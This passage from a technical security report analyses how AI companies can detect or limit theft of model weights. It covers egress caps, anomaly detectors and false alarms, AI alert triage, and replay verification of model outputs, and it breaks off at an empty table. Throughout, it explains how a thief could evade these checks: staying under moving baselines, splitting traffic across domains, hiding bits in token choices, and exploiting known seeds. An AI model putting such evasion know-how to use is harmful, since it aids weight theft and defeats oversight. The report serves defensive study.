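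Current traffic casts doubt on this argument. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 3 trillion parameters would train on 60 trillion tokens, which Google's APIs process in 31 hours. If a single model handled all of this traffic, it would reach Greenblatt's upper limit of 100 times as many tokens in about 130 days. But Google offers several models, and if the best one handles a tenth of the traffic, it would take three and a half years to reach the limit, by which time a newer model will probably have replaced it. The argument therefore depends on how much of the traffic goes to the best model, which can't be determined from the published totals.

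Greenblatt also made a rough forecast for GPT-6. He assumed the model would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the output would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the 100 TB he expected the weights to occupy.

His guess about the amount of text was good. At 7.5 TB a day, OpenAI as a whole produces 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in about seven months. His guess about the model's size seems much too high, although OpenAI hasn't published the real figure. A model with 6 trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 3 TB, less than a third of the 10 TB of compressed text. At the measured compression ratio of 0.09, the text would take up 144 TB, 48 times the size of the model.

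Greenblatt had named the likely reasons. His forecast ignored efficiency improvements that let developers build better models with fewer parameters. He also made an exception for cheaper models that serve very many people, because developers train these on far more data than they would under the Chinchilla rule, to make them cheaper to run. His more cautious claim, that total output would exceed the size of the best model by no more than a few orders of magnitude, still holds, since even without compression, seven months of OpenAI's text is about 530 times as large as a 3 TB model.

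### Public service and internal use

The ratio is far better for a model that only the company's own staff use. Based on about 20 fellow AI safety researchers, Rinberg estimated that a group of that size receives 5 GB of model output a week, including the output of coding agents, and sends the model about 20 times as much data. The table extends this to 1,000 researchers and compares both groups with a public service, assuming a 1 TB model and compression with adapters.

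| Users | Compressed output per year | Multiple of RAND's 5 percent | Time to take 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers | 23 GB | 0.5 | 43 years |
| 1,000 researchers | 1.2 TB | 23 | 10 months |
| Public service at 1 TB a day | 33 TB | 660 | 11 days |

The small group fits well within RAND's limit. A thousand researchers don't, but a cap large enough for them could still delay the theft of the full file for most of a year, or of an effective 100 GB for a month. Greenblatt would reduce their traffic further by putting their servers in a separate data centre next to the model, so that only their results count towards the limit on outbound data.

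A company can also set different limits for different models. Rinberg and colleagues describe tiers in which the most capable model has the tightest limit and communicates only with a weaker one, which writes the full answers for users. This helps if the danger grows with capability. But if every model above a certain level needs the strictest protection, and the weaker model is above that level, then it needs a tight limit too, even though it must still send full answers to users.

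The ratio can also be bad for the defender in internal use if the secret is small. Rinberg and colleagues consider an organisation that runs an open model with a private adapter of 100 MB. With 1 GB of output a day, a thief could take the adapter in 2.4 hours. Compressing the output with adapters would extend this to about a day.

### Images, speech and video

All these estimates are for text, but Brown and colleagues also estimate how much data a typical user might receive in other forms. The table applies their figures to 100 million daily users and a model of 3.6 TB, the size they assume for a model like GPT-4.

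| Output per user per day | Data per user | Total per day | Time to send 3.6 TB at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 3 TB | 29 hours |
| 1 image | 1.5 MB | 150 TB | 35 minutes |
| 30 minutes of speech | 28.8 MB | 2,880 TB | Under 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes of video | 1.1 GB | 112,500 TB | 3 seconds |

One image a day takes up as much data as 500 pages of text. The figures for images, sound and video already assume standard compression, so compressing them further would save less than compressing plain text.

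Brown and colleagues suggest having the protected language model send out text, which a less valuable model outside the limit turns into speech or pictures. Half an hour of speech contains about 4,500 words, which take up 27 KB as text, a thousandth of the size of the recording. This works well for a voice assistant that reads out written answers, but not if the protected model itself generates the sound or image. The finished file then has to cross the link, and a cap high enough for a popular video service would let the weights out within seconds.

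## Can a learned detector catch slow theft without too many false alarms?

A slow theft adds little to any hour's traffic, so a detector can catch it only with a low threshold, which causes more false alarms. Whether a company can tolerate them depends largely on how many events the detector scores and how much normal traffic varies.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose 10 million flows, or connections, leave a network in a day, and one of them is a theft. The detector catches every theft and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless flows. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms and one correct one, so an alarm is right about once in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

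P(theft | alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of events that are thefts), d is the share of thefts that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that it flags). With b = 10⁻⁷, d = 1 and f = 10⁻³, only about 1 alarm in 10,000 is a real theft. Better recognition of theft would not raise that share, because the detector already catches every theft. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to 1 in 10 million.

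Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered an easier case. A hypothetical site with a couple of dozen users produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two attempted intrusions. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. If the detector catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of the alarms are still real. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alarms. He doubted that any detector could achieve a rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

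Attempts to steal model weights are presumably much rarer than two a day. If a company faces one serious attempt in ten years, almost every alarm will be false, however good the detector is. The number of false alarms the security team has to investigate is then a more useful measure than the share of alarms that are correct.

### Fewer decisions and steadier traffic

A detector that makes fewer decisions raises fewer false alarms. Suppose the 10 million flows come from 1,000 servers. The detector can score the total that each server sends in an hour or a day instead of each flow. The table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent throughout.

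| What the detector scores | Scores per day | False alarms per day | False alarms in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flow | 10 million | 10,000 | 36.5 million |
| Each server, every hour | 24,000 | 24 | 87,600 |
| Each server, every day | 1,000 | 1 | 3,650 |
| The whole site, every day | 1 | 0.001 | 4 |

With daily totals for each server, an alarm on the day of a theft has an even chance of being right.

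The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A thief can misuse it by registering a domain and looking up names under it that contain pieces of stolen data, because those lookups reach the domain owner's server. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) describes a detector that groups lookups by domain and time period before scoring them. On a real network with up to 47 million lookups an hour, it wrongly flagged only 18 domains in six days. A detector that judged each lookup separately, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, would have raised 47,000 false alarms in the busiest hour.

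Pooling also changes which thefts are easy to detect. A thief who adds slightly less than 160 MB an hour to each of 1,000 servers like the one in the earlier example can take an effective 100 GB in 38 minutes without setting off any of their alarms. A detector that scores the site's total does much better if the servers' traffic varies independently, because the ups and downs partly cancel out. If each server's hourly traffic has a standard deviation of 40 MB, the standard deviation of the site's hourly total is only 40 × √1,000, or about 1,265 MB. With the alarm threshold again at four standard deviations, the thief can hide about 5 GB an hour and needs 20 hours, or four days if the detector also scores daily totals.

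However, a detector that scores only the site's total traffic could miss a thief who takes 1 GB an hour from a single server, even though the theft would stand out clearly on that server. This is a good reason for RAND's requirement to add up activity both for each user and across all users.

Servers that share the same customers tend to be busy at the same time, so their variations don't cancel out. If all 1,000 rise and fall together, the standard deviation of the total is 40 GB an hour and pooling gains nothing. The company can correct for this by predicting traffic from the workload. At 2 bytes per token, for example, a model that has generated a billion tokens should have sent out about 2 GB of text. The detector then needs to score only the difference between actual and predicted traffic. The token count has to come from a machine that the thief doesn't control.

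Steadier traffic makes slow theft easier to detect. If the standard deviation falls to a tenth, a thief can hide only a tenth as much data, and the four-day theft takes 40 days. Companies can steady their traffic somewhat by moving backups to a separate link, sending logs in regular batches and limiting each server to a few destinations. Filling quiet periods with dummy data would make the volume constant, but the thief could then replace the dummy data with weights without changing the total.

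### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In their 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why few organisations used learned anomaly detectors despite many years of research. They argued that intrusion detection is a harder kind of problem than spam filtering or product recommendation, where machine learning was already successful.

Machine learning works best with many examples of everything it has to recognise. A spam filter is trained on millions of unwanted messages, whereas an anomaly detector is trained mostly on normal traffic and has to treat whatever looks different as a possible attack. Errors also matter more in attack detection. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

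Sommer and Paxson also argued that normal network traffic varies far more than people expect, especially over short periods, so unusual events are common and mostly harmless. Finally, researchers lacked good test data. Organisations rarely share real traffic because it contains private information, and the two standard public datasets were already about ten years old. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and making sure its users understand what it can and cannot detect, rather than abandoning machine learning for this purpose.

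An inference cluster has close to such a narrow task, because it only runs a finished model for users. Its servers receive requests, return answers through a known gateway and run few other programs. The objection about varied traffic is much weaker here, although answers differ in length and demand changes during the day. The lack of test data is also less serious for the company, which can record its own traffic and add simulated thefts, but outsiders still can't check the results. The other two objections apply in full, because the company has probably never recorded a real theft of its weights, and a false alarm may interrupt service to customers.

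All four objections hold on a research cluster. Researchers start new kinds of experiments every week, move large datasets and saved copies of models, and install new tools. A 500 GB transfer to a server that nobody has used before may be theft or ordinary work. Simulated thefts are also less useful for testing, because last month's traffic is a poor guide to next month's.

### Measured results on DNS theft

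In *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai (2023) ran one of the largest tests of detectors for data theft. They collected about 51 billion DNS lookups from 753 organisations over eight days. For the main comparison, they used 5 billion of these that they could trace to nearly 130,000 machines. They then gave 1 percent of the machines artificial theft traffic that imitated a tunnelling program and two pieces of malware from real attacks.

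Their own detector estimates how much distinct information the lookups carry to each domain and raises an alarm above a fixed threshold. The researchers set this threshold using a day of past traffic, but the detector does not learn a model of normal behaviour. Allowing fewer false positives requires a higher threshold, so slower thefts escape. The last column shows how long a thief would need to send 100 GB to a single domain at the slowest rate the detector can catch.

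| Allowed false-positive rate | Slowest theft caught | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.7 bytes per second | 4,500 years |
| 0.1 percent | 5 bytes per second | 630 years |
| 0.01 percent | 65 bytes per second | 49 years |
| 0.001 percent | 275 bytes per second | 11.5 years |

At the 1 percent setting, the threshold detector found every affected machine and wrongly flagged 0.37 percent of the others. Ozery and colleagues compared it with two learned detectors based on isolation forests, which repeatedly split the data at random and treat points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest as unusual. One, by Nadler and colleagues, caught 98 to 100 percent of affected machines with 0.7 percent false positives. The other, which scores each lookup separately, achieved similar results. At the strictest setting, however, this second detector missed all the machines affected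 by either kind of malware, while Nadler and colleagues' detector still caught at least 91 percent.

The researchers also ran the detectors on 255 billion lookups from early 2023, without adding any thefts. The simple threshold detector flagged two domains that were receiving hidden data and 15 harmless ones. Nadler and colleagues' detector found the same two but flagged 31 harmless domains, and the detector that judges single lookups found one of the two and flagged 20 harmless domains. One of the two real cases was a security company's simulated theft, and the other belonged to a service that carries private internet traffic over DNS. Learning therefore offered no clear advantage over careful counting in this comparison, although the counting method was the researchers' own.

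These results are encouraging for DNS, but they don't carry over to a model's main outgoing link, because lookups normally contain so little information that even a few bytes per second can stand out. On the server in the worked example, a thief can hide 160 MB an hour, or about 44,000 bytes per second, which is 160 times the highest rate in the table. The threshold also applies to each domain separately, so a thief who used 1,000 domains at just under 275 bytes per second each could send 100 GB in about four days. Ozery and colleagues leave theft across several domains to future work. The company can avoid the problem on servers that hold weights by blocking all lookups of outside names.

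### Newer detectors and unfamiliar networks

Recent studies often report near-perfect results on data similar to the training data. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (Muntaka, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on 184,548 flows from controlled experiments. The detector's first stage separates ordinary traffic from traffic on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. It made only two false positives among 32,318 ordinary flows. At that rate, a network with 10 million flows a day would still get about 600 false alarms daily.

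Their second stage tries to tell theft from legitimate use of I2P. It caught 92.85 percent of the "exfiltration" flows and wrongly flagged 12.57 percent of the legitimate ones. The researchers counted all file transfers and file sharing as exfiltration and all web browsing as legitimate, so they tested whether the detector could tell these activities apart, not whether it could recognise unauthorised transfers. About two thirds of the flows counted as exfiltration, a far higher share than on any real network. The researchers did not report the slowest theft the detector could catch. An AI company could probably rely on the first stage alone, since a server with access to the weights has no good reason to use I2P.

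Detectors often perform much worse on networks they weren't trained on. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) summarises several earlier tests of this. In one, four attack detectors were almost perfect on data from the company network they were trained on, but did no better than chance on three other versions of the dataset. Another study, of industrial devices, found drops of up to 30 percentage points in the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right.

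*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance between two public datasets. The best model on familiar data, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), did much worse when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the datasets shared only seven features, so the models had less information.

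Petrov, Ruffing and colleagues (2025), in *Domainator*, found the same weakness in a detector built specifically for hidden DNS traffic. They trained a random forest on recordings of seven malware samples and tunnelling tools. On recordings made by other researchers, it correctly classified about 96 percent of the harmless traffic, but in several cases it caught less than 5 percent of the hidden traffic. A low false-positive rate on a new network can therefore mean that the detector flags little traffic of any kind.

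In a master's dissertation, *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration*, Elaoumari (2025) trained several models on public data to detect theft hidden in encrypted DNS lookups, then tested them on new theft traffic sent at different speeds. When the sender tried to be inconspicuous, some models still caught nearly all of the traffic, but another missed most of it. However, the new traffic contained no harmless flows, so this test could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have achieved a perfect score.

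An AI company can avoid some of these failures by learning the baseline from its own network. But it still has few real thefts to learn from, and its network may change so much within a year that the baseline no longer fits.

None of these studies tested the theft of model weights over a network. Brown and colleagues model a slow theft of this kind but assume a fixed daily chance of detection instead of measuring one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports tests with simulated weight theft, but its method examines the model's answers rather than network flows. No public results therefore show how often a detector would raise false alarms on an AI company's own links, or how slow a theft it could catch there.

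### Staying below a baseline that moves

Ozery and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who knows the detector's threshold can stay below it by sending data more slowly, and that lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. A thief with access to a company's network may also be able to estimate the baseline by observing normal traffic, without seeing the detector.

A slow thief can hide more data at a site with more legitimate traffic. At a site that sends out 500 GB a day, a thief who adds 1 percent to that will have taken 100 GB after 20 days. If outbound traffic normally varies by more than 1 percent from day to day, the theft will be hard to spot in the daily totals.

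Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily chance of detection, which is probably too optimistic about catching such a thief. With a 1 percent chance each day, a 260-day theft would have only a 7 percent chance of escaping notice. But a detector that misses a small, steady transfer on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. A longer theft is more likely to be caught only if each day adds new evidence, for example because the detector keeps a running total or a different analyst checks a random sample of the traffic.

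Baselines also go out of date, a problem known as drift. If a research team's traffic grows by 10 percent a month, a server that averaged 200 MB an hour when the detector learned its baseline will average 390 MB after seven months, so an ordinary hour will exceed the alarm threshold of 360 MB. A new training method, a move to another cloud provider or a few hundred AI agents working overnight can also change the destinations and timing of traffic within a day.

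If the detector relearns its baseline every month from the latest traffic, a theft that grows slowly enough will look like growth in legitimate work. Keeping an old baseline for comparison would reveal the long-term rise, but not its cause. A stricter rule would require a person's approval before the baseline can rise above a certain level. That is more or less an egress cap, but one that depends on software and on people's willingness to refuse.

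An inference cluster has less drift than a research cluster because its job stays the same. The company usually knows in advance when it will change the model or add a feature, so it can relearn the baseline then and investigate any other changes. Researchers change their work without telling the security team, and requiring them to announce every experiment would remove much of detection's advantage over a cap.

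### AI systems that sort alerts

Large organisations already receive more alerts than people can investigate. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI systems for sorting alerts, reports that security teams often receive tens of thousands a day, and cites research in which nearly 99 percent were false. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, 10,000 alerts take more than 200 eight-hour days. AI systems can investigate many alerts at once, at any time of day, so some of the base-rate problem may come down to the cost of running them. They must also be accurate, because an alert they wrongly close may never reach a person.

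*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on two small sets of alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones in the first set. GPT-5 correctly classified all 30 false alerts in the second set but missed one of the five real attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate reliably how often a model would miss one. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

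The larger test by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, is closer to an analyst's work. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The AI system saw one alert at a time and had to search the logs for evidence before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. With each of five common ways of organising a language model's work, the system missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts.

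The models often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one of the five designs, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among several AI agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges that decision without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third judges the case and can ask for more evidence. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. This system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. These figures imply that it passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, 10,000 false alarms a day would shrink to about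 120. The system worked almost as well with a small open model, which a company could run inside its own protected network.

The attack in this test was much easier to detect than a careful theft would be. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a web server, and none came from data leaving the network. Two alert types, both for failed web requests, accounted for 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed rule that flagged every alert of these two types would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts, slightly more than the AI system did, with no false alarms. The system wasn't given this rule in advance, but its result is still weak evidence of how well it would tell malicious activity from harmless activity when the two look alike.

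AI triage only helps with thefts that set off an alarm, but it can make a lower alarm threshold practical. In Ozery and colleagues' main test, raising the allowed false-positive rate from 0.001 to 1 percent made it possible to catch thefts almost 400 times slower, but 434 machines were wrongly flagged in six days, or about 72 a day. If an AI system passed on 1.2 percent of these, analysts would have to look at about one a day. The system would have to be equally good at judging alerts about slow theft. That is doubtful, because thefts caught at a lower threshold look more like normal traffic.

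## Can checking a model's answers give detection a guarantee?

A detector that scores traffic volumes has no guaranteed limit on how much it will miss. A company can check its model's answers more strictly, because it knows which program should have produced them and can run that program again. On the servers that run the model, it can block file transfers and most outside connections, but the answers are the one kind of traffic it cannot shut off, because they have to reach users. An intruder who controls one of these servers could hide pieces of the weights in answers to an accomplice posing as a customer.

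A site that sends out 1 TB of text a day sends about 500 billion tokens, each of which can carry at most about 17 bits. Any check on the answers is meant to lower that maximum, ideally to a provable limit.

### Filters for suspicious text

The simplest filter searches for patterns that don't belong in an answer, such as long runs of random characters or passages from a confidential file. Many companies already use data loss prevention software that compares outgoing traffic with known secrets. Borders and Prakash point out in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* that such systems stop naive leaks but cannot recognise encrypted ones. A rule against random-looking text would catch some of these but would also flag customers who ask for code that contains keys or encoded images.

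*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a 2024 post by Adam Karvonen, proposed a more general test. A small language model reads the outgoing text and measures how well it predicts each token. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per token, so text that averages 3 bits has a perplexity of 8. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of at least 100,000, so the filter would flag them at once.

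Karvonen argued that the filter could raise many false alarms and still work. If the company released up to 100 MB of flagged text a day without further checks, a thief would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to send out 2 TB this way. The filter could also run after the company had sent the answers, so users wouldn't have to wait for it.

A commenter objected that a thief with full control of the data centre could hide data in ordinary language. Most sentences have many natural wordings, and the choice among them can carry information. Text that averages c bits per token under the filter's model can hide up to c bits per token. The weak model that compressed chatbot answers to 0.18 of their size needed about 3 bits per token, so a filter that passes normal answers could also pass about 3 hidden bits per token. That is about 180 GB a day, as much as the compressed answers.

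The commenter preferred compression because it gives the same limit and a simple device can enforce it by counting bits. Karvonen replied that a filter still helps if the thief controls only some of the machines, and that text becomes less natural as it carries more hidden data. But he had no measurements of this trade-off, and without them a filter offers no guarantee.

Older research suggests a better approach than trying to recognise secrets. *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) measured how much information outbound web traffic could contain. Most of a browser's request repeats earlier requests, follows the rules of the protocol or comes from a page that the server has just sent, so software can predict those parts and subtract them. A patent application by Borders from the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing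 or measuring information content*, reports that this removed 98.5 percent of the bytes in real web browsing. A leak has to fit into what remains. An AI company can subtract far more from its model's answers, because it can calculate almost every token in advance.

### Replay verification step by step

A language model chooses each token partly at random. The software derives its random numbers from a starting number, the random seed, so anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat nearly all of its choices. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues built their 2025 scheme for detecting weight theft on this fact. It works as follows:

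1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and its code.
2. A separate process picks a random sample of these records and keeps the selection secret.
3. An isolated, trusted server reruns the model on each selected record and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. The server scores each token in the logged answer by how plausible it is that an honest machine chose it.
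5. If a score falls below a threshold, which the company has set using honest traffic, the server flags the token.

In the third step, the trusted server reads the logged answer in a single pass and calculates at each position what should have come next, given the logged text up to that point. If it wrote a new answer instead, one harmless difference near the beginning could change everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that reading text this way is often three to five times faster than writing it.

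Their paper also describes how to score the tokens. In a common sampling method, the model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ, and the software adds a random number gᵢ derived from the seed:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The model outputs the token with the highest z. The trusted server calculates the same totals and subtracts the logged token's total from the highest one to get the gap. Suppose "large" has a total of 5.10, "big" has 5.08 and "purple" has 1.40. If the logged token is "large", the gap is 0. If it is "big", the gap is 0.02, which a rounding difference could explain. If it is "purple", the gap is 3.70, which is very hard to explain by any honest cause.

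This check is much stricter than a perplexity filter because it usually accepts only one word for a given seed. A perplexity filter would accept "large", "big" and several other sensible words, whatever the seed.

A small sample is enough to catch a large theft. At 2 KB per answer, the site sends out 500 million answers a day. Stealing 100 GB takes at least 50 million answers, even if they contain nothing but stolen data. Checking one answer in 10,000 would include about 5,000 of these, no matter how slowly the thief worked. But a 1 MB secret fits into 500 answers, and the chance of checking even one of them is about 5 percent.

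### Why honest reruns differ

If reruns always matched honest answers exactly, any difference would prove that something was wrong, and a thief could hide nothing in the wording of a checked answer. In practice, the small differences that make exact compression unreliable also affect reruns. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them one by one, each sum of 1,004 rounds back to 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000 and 4 + 4 makes 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

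*CoRun* (2026) describes how the software divides such sums into parts according to the shape of its input, which depends on how many requests the chip is processing together. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab calls this varying load the main reason the same request can produce different answers. Different types of chip also add numbers in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests in the same batch can affect which experts process a token.

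These differences rarely change the chosen token, since the top two candidates must be almost tied for that to happen. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and that where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidates. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed, about 95 percent of the points in the text had a single continuation. For a small Llama model on the researchers' own machines, the figure was 99.8 percent.

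Engineers can remove the variation by making the chip add in the same order whatever the load, but this can slow the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that required exact repeatability cut a server's throughput by 56 percent, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower method too. Five months later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported exactly repeatable calculations with minimal overhead. If other developers can match this, the trusted server could require identical tokens. It would still need reliable logs and the same type of hardware as the servers it checks, and many companies use several types.

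Some services also speed up a large model by having a smaller one draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Depending on the acceptance rule, more than one token may be legitimate at a given position. A thief could then hide more data in the choice of tokens, unless the trusted server also reruns the drafting.

### The limit and its proof

As long as honest answers vary, a thief can try to hide data in the variation, but Rinberg and colleagues proved a limit on how much. Let t be the threshold in bits per token and L the number of tokens in an answer. An answer passes only if an honest server would produce it from that prompt and seed with a probability of at least 2^(−tL). Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, at most 2^(tL) answers can pass, so the thief's choice among them can convey at most tL bits.

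The paper's Theorem 5.1 states this as a limit on a thief who tries to send a random secret of n bits in one answer without causing an alarm. It simplifies to

P(success) ≤ 2^(tL − n)

With t = 0.1 and L = 500, tL is 50 bits, so the chance of getting a 60-bit secret past the check is at most 2^(−10), or about 1 in 1,000. This limit holds for any method of hiding data, even if the thief knows the model, the seed and the rules of the check. Detectors that learn from past traffic offer no comparable guarantee, because their test results apply only to attacks similar to the ones tested.

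The theorem is much less helpful about false alarms. It limits the chance of flagging an honest answer of L tokens to V^L × 2^(−tL), where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000, this exceeds 1 at any threshold t below about 17 bits per token, so it gives no guarantee there. The company has to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

A thief who doesn't know the seed faces a tighter limit. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the thief can send out about 0.02 bits per token. This limit requires keeping the seed secret and restricting how many candidate answers the thief can try. Rinberg and colleagues call the model behind this figure very simplified, since a thief might find prompts that produce more positions with two acceptable tokens.

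### What the company has to trust

The proof covers only the wording of the answers. It assumes that nothing leaks through their timing or through any other connection, and that every outgoing message belongs to an incoming request. The gateway must log what was actually sent, because an intruder who can log an honest answer while sending a different one defeats the scheme. The scheme also fails if anyone can edit the logs afterwards or predict which records the trusted server will check.

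The seeds for the random numbers must also come from a source that the intruder can't influence. Someone who can try different seeds until one produces an answer that encodes the information they want to send can leak it while every answer still matches its seed. The paper is inconsistent on this point. In its description of the attacker, outside accomplices can choose seeds, but its list of assumptions rules this out. A gateway that generates every seed itself would avoid the problem.

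The hardest requirement to meet is probably a trusted server that stays uncompromised while an intruder controls the others. It could run simple code that rarely changes, and use a version of the software saved before the intrusion. Separate teams could also run several such servers, but each server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. A hard cap on outbound data suits a trusted server well because it needs to send out little data. If it checks 50,000 answers a day and sends out one byte for each, stealing a terabyte would take about 55,000 years.

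In principle, mathematical proofs could replace the trusted server. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a machine performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters, or more than 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* lists such proofs as one of three ways to check compliance with agreements on the use of AI chips. The other two rerun the model inside a sealed enclosure that one of the parties controls. That design also limits the amount of output that a permitted calculation can't explain, so replay verification could be useful even if the two sides don't trust each other's hardware.

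### Results on four open models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. To calculate how much data a thief could send, they counted the tokens the check would accept at each position. A position with only one acceptable token can carry no information, one with two can carry one bit, and one with four can carry two bits.

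The seed-based score gave its worst rating to about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the 30-billion-parameter model. So the researchers added a second test, which checks whether the token is among the model's top choices before the random numbers are applied. An implausible token counts as suspicious if it passes this test and dangerous if it fails. With both tests, less than 0.5 percent of the maximum information could get through on this model, and fewer than 0.01 percent of tokens were false positives. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

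Half a percent of 17 bits is 0.085 bits per token. At the site that sends out 1 TB a day, a thief could then take at most 5 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. A thief could still steal a model with an effective size of 100 GB in about 20 days.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can replace every answer with gibberish, which even a crude filter would catch. Compared with the 180 GB a day that a thief could get past a perplexity filter, the slowdown is about 36-fold, which is still large for a check that customers wouldn't notice.

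The 5 GB figure is also based on ordinary conversations. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that the slowdown falls to between 60 and 118 times if the thief controls the prompts as well as the server.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged token. If the company checks 50,000 such answers a day, it will get about 5,000 flagged tokens daily without any theft. Other detectors have the same base-rate problem. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the scores and when to raise an alarm.

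### A running test with a limit on false alarms

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published in October 2026 by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, fills this gap with a test that adds up evidence across answers. It guarantees that an honest system has at most a 1 percent chance of ever causing a false alarm, however long the test runs.

The test first uses 250 answers from a period when the company knows the server is honest. It uses half of them to define seven events of increasing severity. Each event occurs when an answer contains at least one unexpected token at a position where the gap between the top two candidates was at least a certain size. The test uses the other half to calculate an upper estimate, q, of how often each event happens when the server is honest.

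The evidence for each event starts at 1. After every answer, the test multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The stake, λ, is a number the test chooses from earlier answers only. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. An answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without it halves the evidence. If the event happens in 10 percent of answers, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If a theft makes the event happen in half of all answers, the evidence typically grows about 200-fold within 11 answers.

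In a fair casino, a gambler who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however they bet. The test raises an alarm when the average evidence across the seven events reaches 200, which for the same reason limits the risk of a false alarm to 0.5 percent. The chance that the initial estimates were too low adds another 0.5 percent.

The researchers tried the test on four open models, with 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each setting. When the thief didn't know the seed, the test caught every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms on honest sequences.

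They also turned the earlier check into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It missed every theft by a thief without the seed, because the altered tokens were only suspicious, not dangerous, but it went off on 98 to 100 percent of the honest sequences. That doesn't contradict the low false-positive rate that Rinberg and colleagues reported. For the smallest Llama model, 98.4 percent implies that about four of the 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. If each contained one, that is 4 out of 52,367 tokens, or 0.008 percent. The individual scores were about as accurate as reported, but a single dangerous token is a poor reason to raise an alarm.

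Results were much worse when the thief knew the seed and could tell which changes would look like rounding differences. The next table shows the fastest leak that the test caught in fewer than one in ten sequences. It applies each rate to a site that sends out 500 billion tokens a day.

| Model | Leak in bits per token | Sequences caught | Leak per day | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
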